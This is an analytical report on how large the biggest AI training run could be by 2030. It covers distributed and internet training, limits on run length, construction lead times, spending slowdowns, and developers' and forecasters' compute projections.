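Epoch AI suspects that the buildings used for Gemini 2.5 were close together, possibly all on Google's campus in New Albany, Ohio, and drew about 40 MW in total. That would fit SemiAnalysis's report that Google's largest AI data centres cluster in two regions, one in Ohio and one in Iowa and Nebraska. The known frontier runs show that synchronous training works between buildings, but they are weak evidence that it would work across the country. The long-distance tests used much smaller models or, in Nvidia's case, only two sites.

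Companies are now building the links for longer distances. Microsoft plans a network to train models across regions of its Azure cloud, and its Fairwater site in Wisconsin is planned to draw several gigawatts. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* quotes SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel as saying Microsoft has signed fibre deals worth over $10 billion. That is about 25 times the cost of Epoch AI's example network, though the fibre may also carry other traffic. Smaller providers sell similar connections. WEKA's *Scaling AI Across Sites* (2026) advertises a 136 Tbps link between data centres 83 km apart, with a round trip of 0.9 ms. The 10 GW design would need 44 such links between each pair of neighbouring sites.

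### Training over the open internet

Some groups pool computers that belong to many owners. A typical home connection uploads about 60 million bits per second, and Epoch AI calculates that training DeepSeek-V3 over such connections with ordinary data parallelism would take 5,000 years. These groups therefore rely on DiLoCo-like methods and heavy compression.

The largest such run with published results is Covenant-72B. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes how participants with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips each could join and leave freely. In each round, participants took 30 training steps locally, then sent only the largest 64 of every 4,096 changes to the model, at 2 bits each, which made the messages over 146 times smaller. Each participant kept a record of what it had left out and added it to later rounds. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in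 LLM Pretraining* (2025), which introduced the compression method, reports that sending data over the internet slowed training very little.

The finished model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B from 2023, which was trained on almost twice as many tokens. It scored lower than Llama 2 on some other tests, such as HellaSwag (80.6% against 84.3%). The comparison is loose because the two models were trained on different data.

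The run trained a 72-billion-parameter model on 1.1 trillion tokens, using about 5e23 FLOP. That is a thousandth of Grok 4's training compute and about 1/400,000 of the projected run's. In December 2025, Epoch AI found that the compute used in the largest training runs conducted over the internet had grown 20-fold a year since 2020, while the compute used in frontier runs had grown fivefold a year. If both rates continued, the internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years.

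Epoch AI doubts that open networks will reach the size of the projected run, mainly because volunteers and small companies can't gather enough chips. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, reached a peak speed that would give 2e25 FLOP in 100 days. A network with as much invested in it as Bitcoin's, around $30 billion, could reach 3e27 FLOP. The projected run would need almost 70 times as much, so open networks don't increase the size of the largest run feasible by 2030. They are mainly useful here as tests of low-communication methods on larger models than those in the laboratories' published tests.

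### Why developers still build giant campuses

Developers go to great trouble to find gigawatts of power at a single site. Crusoe, for example, says that its 1.8 GW campus in Wyoming could grow to 10 GW. Transformer argues that this preference implies a substantial loss of efficiency when training is spread out.

Epoch AI agrees that companies will prefer single campuses where they can get them, but its reasons have little to do with chip efficiency. Long links add points of failure, complicate the software, and need many permits when the fibre crosses several states. A single campus is also safer if future training methods need more communication, because it can run any method that distant sites can, and some that they can't.

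The advantages of a single site shrink as the power requirement grows. Larger sites wait longer for a grid connection, and even the highest-capacity US transmission lines carry only 6 to 7 GW over long distances. Utilities also worry about building for one very large customer that might go bankrupt, while several smaller sites would be easier to lease to someone else. Epoch AI expects developers to build single sites of up to about a gigawatt, and to prefer networks of sites once they need more than 10 GW.

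Epoch AI says the plants on the 23-site map are unlikely to have that much power available for data centres. It also cites research that found 76 GW of spare capacity on the US grid, provided data centres reduce their power use for about 22 hours a year when demand peaks. In ordinary synchronous training, a site that slows down delays all the others unless the developer moves some of its work elsewhere. Decoupled DiLoCo would handle such interruptions more easily.

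Developers therefore seem to prefer large campuses for convenience, and their preference is poor evidence that a distributed run of 2e29 FLOP would fail. The largest feasible run still depends on whether a developer is willing to use several sites, since one that insists on a single site has to find 5 GW or more there or accept a smaller run.

### Why reinforcement learning spreads more easily

In reinforcement learning, the computers that generate attempts at tasks don't have to exchange gradients. They need a recent copy of the model and send back only text and scores. Generation also takes more chip time than the update that follows, because the chips spend much of that time waiting for data from memory.

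In asynchronous reinforcement learning, remote sites often use a copy of the model that is 2 to 5 updates old, so they can keep working while the next one arrives. Sending a model with 41 trillion parameters at 8 bits each over a 1 Tbps link would take about five and a half minutes. That would be far too slow for an exchange after every batch of pre-training, but it is manageable if generating a round of attempts takes longer than the transfer.

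Prime Intellect, a company that develops decentralised training, used this approach for INTELLECT-2. According to Epoch AI, more than 800 machines generated attempts for a 32-billion-parameter model, using four times as much compute as the machines that updated it. The ratio was this high partly because the system discarded groups of attempts that gave the model nothing to learn from. If half of a 2e29 FLOP run went to reinforcement learning with the same four-to-one split, about 40% of the run's compute could come from sites with fairly ordinary connections. However, Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-3, the larger successor to INTELLECT-2, in a centralised cluster.

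## Projections in which growth slows before 2030

The largest training run will reach 2e29 FLOP in 2030 only if training compute keeps growing about fourfold a year. In some forecasts, growth slows before then because runs stop getting longer, large projects take longer to build, or investors stop raising their spending. Most of these forecasts imply that the largest run in 2030 will use between 3e28 and 2e29 FLOP.

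### Why runs will stop getting longer

A developer that starts a run today is largely committed to today's chips and training methods. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, asked when a developer with a fixed budget and deadline should start. In a ten-month run, starting a month later costs a tenth of the computing time. That is worthwhile if a month's progress makes the run more than about a tenth more efficient. If efficiency improves at a continuous rate g per year, the amount of useful compute by the deadline is proportional to:

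run length × e^(−g × run length)

This is largest when the run lasts 1 ÷ g years, so faster improvement while the developer waits makes the best run shorter.

| What improves while the developer waits | Rate per year (g) | Best run length |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 0.28 | 3.6 years |
| Chips and algorithms | 0.82 | 1.2 years |
| Chips and budgets | 1.31 | 9.1 months |
| Chips, algorithms and budgets | 1.85 | 6.5 months |

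The last two rows assume that the developer can't add chips during the run. Epoch AI now thinks developers can do this with some engineering effort, so its later update leaves budgets out. It uses threefold annual progress in algorithms and 1.35-fold progress in computing speed per dollar:

12 ÷ (ln 3 + ln 1.35) ≈ 8.6 months

The 90% interval for the maximum length of a training run is wide, at 6.1 to 14.2 months, mostly because it is uncertain how fast algorithms improve. Training runs have lengthened by about 1.4× a year since 2020, and at that pace they would reach the limit in May 2027, with a range of August 2025 to September 2029.

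The limit on run length may be too long because it leaves out budgets. In May 2026 Sevilla and colleagues added a case in which the developer buys new chips as its budget grows but must keep its original algorithms. Most of the compute then comes late in the run, so starting later with better algorithms loses little compute. With the 2022 growth rates, the best length is 10.2 months. With threefold progress in algorithms and Epoch AI's latest rates, 1.49× a year for chip performance per dollar and 3.5× for training costs, the same formula gives about six months.

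A run can somewhat exceed this limit without losing much, however. If 8.6 months is the best length, a 12-month run loses only about 6% of the useful compute, and a run twice the best length loses 26%. Bugs, hardware failures and competitors' releases are all reasons to keep runs shorter. Developers that rent chips have another reason, since they can wait for prices to fall and then use more chips at once.

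### Growth without longer runs

Epoch AI took 19 frontier language models with known training times and calculated how much compute their hardware would have supplied in a year. That amount grew 3.2× a year (90% interval 2.3–4.3), while actual training compute grew 4.8× a year (4.1–5.6). If both trends continue, a typical frontier run would last a full year in March 2029 (90% interval February 2028 to November 2030). It would reach three years in 2031, if developers accepted runs that long.

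Epoch AI attributes about a third of past growth in training compute to longer training runs, which fits its earlier estimate that runs lengthened 1.5× a year after 2018. If runs lengthened 1.4× a year while total compute grew 4.8× a year, the share is closer to a fifth on a logarithmic scale.

It is also unclear how fast compute would grow once training runs stop getting longer. The comparison gives 3.2× a year, but Epoch AI says the computing power used for frontier runs, which should be the same quantity, grows around 2.4× a year. The table shows the run each rate would produce by mid-2030, starting from Llama 3.1 405B in mid-2024.

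| Runs stop lengthening | Then 3.2× a year | Then 2.4× a year |
|---|---|---|
| Not before mid-2030 | 4.6e29 FLOP | 4.6e29 FLOP |
| March 2029, at 12 months | 2.7e29 FLOP | 1.9e29 FLOP |
| May 2027, at about 9 months | 1.3e29 FLOP | 5e28 FLOP |

A 12-month limit on the length of training runs would take effect too late to matter much by 2030. A nine-month limit would reduce the largest run by a factor of about four to nine, unless developers added chips faster. Neither limit would lower Epoch AI's 2024 estimate of the largest feasible run, which already assumed runs of two to nine months.

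### Longer lead times

In 2025 Epoch AI argued that the growth of computing capacity would slow as projects became larger. Investors are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold expansion at once without knowing what it will earn. They are more likely to pay for a tenfold expansion, see how much money the new models make, and then decide on the next. Each expansion also takes longer than the last, because it depends on slower kinds of construction.

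| What the developer has to wait for | Investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | About 0 |
| Purchased chips | $30 million to $1 billion | 6 months |
| A data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

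From the top of the table to the bottom, investment rises 10,000-fold and the lead time rises by four to five years, or roughly a year for every tenfold increase in investment.

At the time of Epoch AI's analysis, OpenAI's computing hardware was worth over $15 billion, and its value was growing about 2.2× a year. At that rate, it would reach around $1 trillion in about 2030. Epoch AI estimated that longer lead times would delay that until around 2035.

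The five-year delay is hard to reproduce. Growing from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes 1.8 tenfold steps, so one extra year per step adds 1.8 years. Epoch AI says that the delays accumulate, but even if the first step's delay carries over to the second, the total is only 2.6 years. In its conclusion, Epoch AI also mentions eight extra months per tenfold step, or possibly four, instead of a year.

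Without extra delays, OpenAI's hardware would be worth $770 billion after five years. If each tenfold increase took one extra year and the delays did not accumulate, it would be worth about $280 billion. If its value instead grew evenly towards $1 trillion in 2035, it would be worth about $120 billion. Reducing the budget of the 2e29 FLOP run by the same factors gives 7e28 and 3e28 FLOP. The 3e28 figure is probably too low, because accumulating delays would slow growth mostly after 2030.

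Epoch AI also stresses that the argument applies to a developer's whole stock of chips. A developer could keep its training runs growing fivefold a year for another year or two by giving them a larger share of those chips. The final runs of released models took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research spending in 2024, so there is plenty of room to increase their share.

### What construction times show so far

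Gigawatt-scale data centres now take about 2.1 years to build, according to Epoch AI, with a range of 1 to 3.6 years across the sites it tracks. A gigawatt of data centre costs about $24 billion at the prices in Epoch AI's 10 GW design, and the lead-time table gives two to three years for a project of that cost.

Epoch AI measures the 2.1 years from the first visible land clearing or construction, which it finds in satellite images and permits, to the earliest date when the site reaches 1 GW. The lead time in the argument starts earlier, with the investor's decision, and also includes the search for land, the financing and some of the permits. It is therefore longer than 2.1 years, perhaps close to three.

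So the estimate for projects of this size holds up well. It is harder to test whether the delay keeps growing with scale. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days and planned to bring Colossus 2, which is about seven times as large by power, to 1 GW in 12 months. The difference of eight months is roughly in line with Epoch AI's lower figure of eight months per tenfold increase. But xAI builds unusually fast, and two sites are not much evidence.

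Spending hasn't slowed yet. OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute budgets are both growing faster than the 2.2× a year in the 2025 example. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the computing capacity of the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is growth of 3.3× a year. Developers have also shortened the wait for computing capacity by opening large sites in phases and renting capacity from each other.

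Building new chip factories is the hardest remaining step because they have the longest lead times. A factory approved at the end of 2026 would open around 2031, too late for a 2030 run. The chips for that run have to come from existing factories, upgrades, and factories already under construction. These may be enough, since AI chips used only about 5% of the relevant TSMC wafer capacity in 2024.

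### What happens if spending slows

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that computing for current frontier training runs costs about $500 million and that computing for the next generation will cost $1–10 billion. It warns that many companies are struggling to adopt AI and that developers may cut investment sharply if revenue is lower than expected.

Training costs are rising 3.5× a year and performance per dollar 1.49×, so training compute grows about 5.2× a year, close to the observed trend. If spending on the largest run stopped rising, its compute would still grow 1.49× a year because chips improve. The table applies this slowdown to the trend that reaches 2e29 FLOP in mid-2030.

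| Spending on the largest run stops rising | Run in mid-2030 |
|---|---|
| Mid-2027 | 1e28 FLOP |
| Mid-2028 | 2.6e28 FLOP |
| Mid-2029 | 7e28 FLOP |
| Not before mid-2030 | 2e29 FLOP |

A gradual slowdown can have a similar effect. If spending on the largest run only doubled each year from mid-2026, the 2030 run would be about 6e28 FLOP.

Epoch AI's conservative scenario, in which the largest cluster costs $30 billion in 2030, gives a comparable result of 4.5e28 FLOP. Epoch AI assumes that an H100 cost $24,000 to $48,000 in 2023, including its share of servers and networking, and achieved about 5e14 FLOP/s in training. It also assumes that computing speed per dollar then improves 1.3× a year, and that training runs start at 100 days and lengthen 13% a year, reaching about 190 days by mid-2030. The same assumptions give 3e29 FLOP for the $200 billion cluster in the median scenario and 1.5e30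 FLOP for the $1 trillion cluster in the aggressive scenario.

Vladimir Nesov, who publishes forecasts of AI hardware online, expected funding to run short before 2030. In an early post he calculated that the cost of a frontier training system was rising sixfold every two years, which would take it from $22–35 billion in 2026 to $150 billion in 2028 and $900 billion in 2030. He considered the 2028 figure borderline plausible and the 2030 figure out of reach for a single company unless AI had become a transformative commercial success. If funding levelled off in 2028, compute would then grow only 2.2× every two years instead of 14×. Starting from his estimate of 4e27 FLOP for 2026, this gives about 1.2e29 FLOP in 2030.

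### Forecasts of AI progress with slower compute growth

Some forecasters assume that compute growth will slow, to study how this would affect AI's abilities. One example is *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. It assumes compute grows 2.6× a year until 2029, when growth drops to 2× a year and then declines slowly to 1.25× by 2058. METR doesn't give a figure for the largest run, but applying these rates to Grok 4's 5e26 FLOP in mid-2025 gives about 4e28 FLOP in mid-2030.

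*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses OpenAI's spending forecast, as reported in September 2025. Under this forecast, compute grows at close to its past rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards. Even if spending on the largest run stopped rising in mid-2028, the 2030 run would be 2.6e28 FLOP. The forecast therefore implies a 2030 run of between 2.6e28 and 2e29 FLOP.

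Whitfill and colleagues estimated how much a slowdown in compute growth would delay progress in "time horizon", METR's measure of how long a software task AI can complete with a given reliability. They assumed that better algorithms come from experiments, which also need compute. On that assumption, slower compute growth holds back both model size and algorithm quality, and halving the growth rate of compute halves that of the time horizon. Under OpenAI's forecast, AI that completes month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

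One part of this theory was tested by comparing models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Time horizon rose with training compute at a fairly steady rate across about four orders of magnitude, but levelled off slightly for the largest models. If the levelling off is real, the delays would be longer.

METR's model is much less sensitive to a slowdown because AI systems do a growing share of the research. Even with slower compute growth, its median date for automating 99% of AI research is 2032. Whitfill and colleagues rule out this acceleration by assuming that compute, not labour, limits research. How much a smaller 2030 run would affect AI progress therefore depends heavily on an assumption about what limits research, which neither forecast tests.

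### Nesov's forecast of chips, model size and data

Nesov published a more detailed model in 2026. It estimates how much power a leading AI company will have, how much of it will go to pre-training, and which chips will be available. Each run lasts three months at 40% utilisation and uses 8-bit numbers. The figures exclude reinforcement learning.

| Year of model | Power for pre-training | Training compute | Tokens wanted | Shortfall in unique data |
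|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0.3 GW | 1.3e27 FLOP | 160 trillion | None |
| 2027 | 1 GW | 6e27 FLOP | 350 trillion | 1.75× |
| 2028 | 3 GW | 2e28 FLOP | 900 trillion | 4.5× |
| 2029 | 5 GW | 8e28 FLOP | 1,800 trillion | 8.5× |
| 2030 | 7 GW | 1e29 FLOP | 2,000 trillion | 10× |
| 2031 | 11 GW | 2.2e29 FLOP | 3,000 trillion | 15× |

Compute grows 15-fold from 2026 to 2028 but only fivefold from 2028 to 2030. The runs for 2028 and 2029 are larger than the trend behind the 2e29 projection would give. Nesov expects growth to almost stop in 2030 because the company will reserve its newest chips for serving customers. The 2030 run therefore uses the same generation of chips as the 2029 run, with 40% more power.

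The newest systems are valuable for serving models because they have the most memory. The chips must read the model's parameters from memory to produce each token, so a model spread over many racks in sequence responds slowly. Nesov's target is at most 80 tokens per second. He assumes that predicting several tokens at once triples the speed, which leaves 37.5 milliseconds for each pass through the model. One of Nvidia's GB200 racks needs 24 milliseconds to read its entire memory. If half the memory holds parameters, the model can use at most two racks in sequence, which can hold about 27 trillion parameters at 4 bits each.

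In 2024, server memory severely limited model size. The available servers could handle about 1.3 trillion parameters, while the best model for the available training compute would have had 4.2 trillion. Nesov expects that by 2028 servers will have room for about 440 trillion parameters, while the best model for the available compute will have only 240 trillion, so memory will no longer limit model size from then on.

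Data becomes a problem sooner. Nesov assumes 200 trillion tokens of unique data are available, perhaps half of them text. He also assumes that models from 2028 onward will activate only one in 30 of their parameters. Such models need about 240 training tokens per active parameter. The 2030 model would ideally have 8.3 trillion active parameters and ten times as much unique data as is available. Nesov splits the shortfall evenly between model size and repeated data, so the model is about three times as large, with 26 trillion active parameters, and trains on the same data about three times.

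The shortage makes the compute less useful without making the run smaller. Nesov estimates that the improvement from 2028 to 2031 would be about two thirds of that from 2026 to 2028. A developer could reduce the shortage by choosing a less sparse model. The measurements behind the 240-token figure also may not hold for runs this large.

The power estimates matter more for the size of the run. Under these estimates, a leading company will have 10 GW by the end of 2027 and 28 GW by the end of 2029, and will use a quarter of the 28 GW for pre-training. The 10 GW figure is consistent with OpenAI's internal forecast, reported by Epoch AI, of "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. The later figures depend on analysts' forecasts of global supply.

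Much of the gap between Nesov's 1e29 FLOP and Epoch AI's 2e29 comes from the length of the run. If the 2030 run lasted six months instead of three, the same chips would deliver 2e29 FLOP. His model therefore supports the claim that a 2e29 FLOP run is feasible, although he expects developers to train for less time.

### The slower projections beside 2e29

| Projection | Run in 2030 | Fraction of 2e29 |
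|---|---|---|
| Run length stops at 12 months in March 2029 | 1.9e29 to 2.7e29 FLOP | About 1 to 1.4 |
| Run length stops at about 9 months in May 2027 | 5e28 to 1.3e29 FLOP | 1/4 to 2/3 |
| Longer lead times | 3e28 to 7e28 FLOP | 1/7 to 1/3 |
| $30 billion cluster | 4.5e28 FLOP | 1/4 |
| METR's growth rates | 4e28 FLOP | 1/5 |
| Nesov, funding flat after 2028 | 1.2e29 FLOP | 3/5 |
| Nesov's 2026 model | 1e29 FLOP | 1/2 |

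Some of these effects overlap. Longer lead times and cautious investors both reduce the money spent by 2030, so multiplying the two reductions would count the same shortfall twice. But a limit on run length can reduce compute further, even when spending is already limited. If the $30 billion cluster ran for only 100 days, it would deliver about 2.4e28 FLOP, roughly an eighth of the headline figure.

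## Projections by companies, forecasters and official reports

Most of the slower projections assume that developers will run short of money or time before 2030. The developers themselves expect to have far more computing capacity by then, and they usually state that capacity in gigawatts.

### What developers expect to have

OpenAI has given the most detail. Kim, in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, reports that OpenAI told investors in an April 2026 memo that it planned to have 30 GW by 2030. OpenAI had identified more than 8 GW of this, and a source told Kim that the company could see where another 14 GW would come from, which left about 8 GW unaccounted for.

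| Company | End of 2025 | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.9 GW | 5–6 GW | about 12 GW | 30 GW by 2030 |
| Anthropic | 1.4 GW | 5 GW | 9.5 GW | over 15 GW in 2028 |
| xAI | – | – | 10 GW | – |

OpenAI forecasts "low double-digit" gigawatts for 2027, which Epoch AI takes to mean perhaps 12. The 2026 figure for OpenAI comes from outside forecasters. The Anthropic figures come from Parekh's (2026) newsletter post on the company's data centres. Elon Musk set the target for xAI, now part of SpaceX, according to Tom's Hardware (*Elon Musk says xAI will increase data center capacity 7x by 2027*).

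SemiAnalysis reports that Microsoft signed contracts for 10 GW during 2026, mostly for capacity that will open in late 2027 and 2028. Less information is available about Meta and Google. Fortune (2025) mentions Meta's multi-gigawatt project in Louisiana, and The Information reported that both companies had discussed or planned multi-gigawatt expansions. Epoch AI says it doesn't know enough about either company's AI laboratory to measure how fast the laboratory's computing power is growing.

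Adding these totals would count some chips twice, because much of Microsoft's capacity goes to OpenAI and SpaceX rents part of its capacity to Anthropic. SemiAnalysis also thinks it realistic that Microsoft will rent 3 GW from SpaceX.

### From gigawatts to a training run

Epoch AI estimates that the seven US sites of Stargate, OpenAI's main data centre programme, will have over 9 GW and the equivalent of 20 million H100s. That is about 2.2 million per gigawatt. In a 130-day run at 8 bits and 40% utilisation, each gigawatt would deliver:

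2,200,000 × 2e15 × 0.4 × 11,200,000 ≈ 2e28 FLOP

The table applies this to three of the plans. The last column assumes that one final run uses 14% of a company's computing power, as OpenAI's 2024 spending suggests. The 14% comes from giving half the chips to research and 28% of those to the run while it lasts.

| Plan | All chips | Half | 14% |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 12 GW in 2027 | 2.4e29 FLOP | 1.2e29 FLOP | 3e28 FLOP |
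| Anthropic, 15 GW in 2028 | 3e29 FLOP | 1.5e29 FLOP | 4e28 FLOP |
| OpenAI, 30 GW in 2030 | 6e29 FLOP | 3e29 FLOP | 8e28 FLOP |

The 2027 figures are about 10% too high because some of OpenAI's chips will be older, and the 2030 figures are probably too low because chips will have improved. If OpenAI meets its target, a run of 2e29 FLOP would use a third of its chips for 130 days.

The first column is an upper bound that no developer is likely to approach. Most chips are being used to serve customers or run experiments, and many are located where a single training run couldn't use them. *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers* (Uko, 2026) reports that both companies are looking for sites of 20–30 MW while their gigawatt projects lag. One such site draws about as much power as the Llama 3.1 405B run did. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026)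 explains that Anthropic's software assigns different jobs to its different kinds of chip. This helps with serving customers but doesn't combine the chips into one training cluster.

OpenAI says it trained GPT-5.5 at its Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, where Epoch AI estimates that 0.6 GW is operating. That is less than a third of the capacity OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

Based on companies' earlier plans, IFP, a US think tank, expected the largest clusters of 2030 to draw around 5 GW, possibly across several locations. In August 2026 OpenAI leased a 10 GW campus from a SoftBank subsidiary, according to *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026). This is twice the top of Epoch AI's 2024 range for one campus. If the whole campus were running in time, it could deliver 2e29 FLOP in 130 days without using other sites.

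### How far to trust the plans

A capacity figure can mean chips in use, buildings under construction or signed contracts. OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) announced that the company had already secured more than 10 GW in the US, a goal it had originally set for 2029. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026) specifies that this referred to contracts. The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal* notes that OpenAI paused a project in the UK and dropped one in Norway around the same time.

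Companies also gain from announcing large numbers. Investors may see capacity as a sign of future revenue, and suppliers are more willing to expand for a customer with big plans. OpenAI used the figures in its memo to argue that Anthropic was falling behind, when both companies were nearing a stock market listing (Quartz, 2026). It estimated that Anthropic would have 7 to 8 GW at the end of 2027, well below the 9.5 GW that Parekh reports.

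OpenAI's short-term forecasts have been somewhat too high. According to The Information, it expected about 2.4 GW at the end of 2025, but it later reported 1.9 GW. Radar Digital's *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027* (2026) reports that in November 2026 OpenAI was discussing whether to revise its expectations for 2027, after candidates who favour restrictions on data centres won US elections.

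OpenAI's budget provides another check on how much computing capacity it could have by 2030. *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030* (Shilov, 2026) puts the company's projected spending on compute through 2030 at $856 billion. SemiAnalysis says OpenAI pays Microsoft about $14 billion a year for each gigawatt. At that price, the budget would buy 61 gigawatt-years. The plans for 2026 and 2027 would use about 12 of these, leaving enough for an average of 16 GW from 2028 to 2030. That fits growth from 12 GW to about 20 GW over those three years, so reaching 30 GW would require lower prices or a larger budget. With 20 GW, OpenAI would have to use half its chips for 130 days to complete a training run of 2e29 FLOP.

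Anthropic's commitments are firmer than a target because they appear in a filing with the US securities regulator. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $451.6 billion, about half of the total, falls before the end of 2030. At OpenAI's price, this would pay for an average of 7.6 GW from October 2026 through 2030. Anthropic would have to sign more contracts, or pay less per gigawatt, to keep more than 15 GW running from 2028.

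The world can probably build enough data centres for OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2027 plans. *Datacenters 2027* (Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) forecasts 50 GW of new capacity worldwide that year and counts more than 24 GW already at an advanced stage of construction at just 40 campuses. It was written partly in reply to the investor Brad Gerstner, who guessed that only 25 GW would be built. The two companies plan to add about 11 GW between them in 2027, which is about a fifth of the paper's forecast and nearly half of Gerstner's figure.

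### Aschenbrenner's trillion-dollar cluster

In June 2024, two months before Epoch AI's analysis, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, an essay on where AI was heading. Its chapter *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster* projects that training clusters will become ten times as powerful every two years, or about 3.2 times a year, starting from the one that trained GPT-4. Aschenbrenner gives the size of each cluster, and multiplying GPT-4's 2e25 FLOP by the same growth factors gives the training compute.

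| Year | H100-equivalents | Cost | Power | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 10,000 | $500 million | 10 MW | 2e25 FLOP |
| 2024 | 100,000 | Billions | 100 MW | 2e26 FLOP |
| 2026 | 1 million | Tens of billions | 1 GW | 2e27 FLOP |
| 2028 | 10 million | Hundreds of billions | 10 GW | 2e28 FLOP |
| 2030 | 100 million | Over $1 trillion | 100 GW | 2e29 FLOP |

The last figure is the same as Epoch AI's. Aschenbrenner projects slower growth than Epoch AI's fourfold a year, but he starts from a higher value for 2024, about four times the largest run Epoch AI knew of in the middle of that year. His 2030 cluster has as many chips as Epoch AI's median estimate for one developer, and with longer runs and 8-bit numbers it could reach about 9e29 FLOP, more than the table shows.

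The 100 GW power figure is the weakest part of Aschenbrenner's projection. He assumes 1 kW per H100-equivalent throughout and expects developers to use any efficiency gains for more computing. A trader on a forecasting site called the figure "bonkers", because chips become about twice as energy-efficient every three years. At the efficiency planned for the Stargate sites, 100 million H100-equivalents would draw about 45 GW, which is at the top of Epoch AI's 2024 interval for a distributed run.

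Aschenbrenner argues that American natural gas could power even a 100 GW cluster. He calculates that 40 rigs could drill the 1,200 wells needed in less than a year, and that the power plants would cost about $100 billion, a tenth of the cluster's price. He admits that building enough turbines would be harder. He also doubts that a cluster that large will be necessary, and thinks one costing around $100 billion would probably be enough for AI that matches humans at most tasks.

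Epoch AI studied a hypothetical national AI project, using newer data than Aschenbrenner had. It found that if the US government pooled the country's computing resources, a run of 3e29 FLOP could be possible by the end of 2027. The yearly cost would be a smaller share of US GDP than NASA's budget was during the Apollo programme. This supports Aschenbrenner's view that a determined government could move much faster than the market, but no such project exists.

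### The AI 2027 forecast

*AI 2027* is a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) sets out the computing power behind it. Dean expects the world's stock of AI chips to grow by a factor of 2.25 a year, with chip efficiency improving 1.35-fold and production, limited by packaging and memory, increasing 1.65-fold. He then estimates the leading company's share of the chips and the fraction it uses for training.

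| Model in the scenario | Training period | World chips (H100-equivalents) | Company's share | Used for training | Total compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-0 | October 2024 to May 2025 | 10 million | 6% | 40% | 1e27 FLOP |
| Agent-1 | July 2025 to February 2026 | 18 million | 9% | 40% | 4e27 FLOP |
| Agent-2 | April 2026 to March 2027 | 38 million | 14% | 36% | 2e28 FLOP |
| Agent-3 | March to August 2027 | 60 million | 16% | 24% | 3e28 FLOP |
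| Agent-4 | August to December 2027 | 80 million | 18% | 20% | 4e28 FLOP |

For Agent-2, the three factors give 1.9 million H100-equivalents. With 16-bit numbers, 40% utilisation and about 11 months of training, the hardware formula gives:

1,900,000 × 1e15 × 0.4 × 29,000,000 ≈ 2e28 FLOP

Agent-3 and Agent-4 each add 1e28 FLOP of training to the same large model, nearly all of it post-training. The totals therefore include reinforcement learning, unlike Epoch AI's 2024 estimate.

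Agent-2 has about 12 times as much compute as Epoch AI's trend line gives for March 2027. Most of that gap already exists with Agent-0, which has eight times the trend value. From Agent-0 to Agent-2, compute grows about fivefold a year, close to the past rate for language models. Nesov's 2026 model doesn't reach 2e28 FLOP until 2028, although it counts only pre-training.

Dean considers the estimates of chip production and company shares fairly well informed, but calls the split of chips within the company a best guess. The later figures also assume that AI progress speeds up as the scenario describes. The estimate of 10 GW for the leading company in December 2027 has been more accurate as a guide to intentions, because OpenAI was planning for about that much a year later.

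The forecast ends in 2027, but Dean expects a wafer shortage to slow production growth to about 1.25-fold a year after that. If chip efficiency keeps improving at the same rate, the world would have roughly 500 million H100-equivalents by mid-2030. A run that had Agent-4's shares, lasted 130 days and used 8-bit numbers could then use 1.6e29 FLOP. Even with a marked slowdown, Dean's inputs give a run of nearly the same size as Epoch AI's.

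### Forecasting markets and surveys

Traders on two play-money markets have bet on whether Aschenbrenner's 2030 cluster will exist in time. In *$1T AI training cluster before 2031?*, they gave a 65% chance that one model will be trained using at least $1 trillion worth of chips and data centres. In Epoch AI's aggressive scenario, a cluster of that price delivers 1.5e30 FLOP.

Traders therefore look much more optimistic than Epoch AI, but the question's conditions are easier to meet than they sound. The chips must be networked and train one model, but they don't have to synchronise after every step, so a company could count chips at sites far apart. The market is also small, and traders risk no real money. The other market, *100GW AI training run before 2031?*, requires a run to draw 100 GW for most of its length. A run could use many times 2e29 FLOP without meeting that condition.

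Expert surveys have focused more on what AI will be able to do than on the size of training runs. In a study by the Forecasting Research Institute, for example, experts gave a 50% chance that models would solve 75% of a set of undergraduate-level mathematics problems by 2030. Such answers reflect expectations about both compute and better algorithms, so readers can't infer from them how large a run the experts had in mind.

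### What official reports take from Epoch AI

Both editions of the *International AI Safety Report* rely on Epoch AI, the 2025 edition for its chart of the four limits and the 2026 edition for its range of power needs. The 2026 edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) also had an Epoch AI researcher in its writing group.

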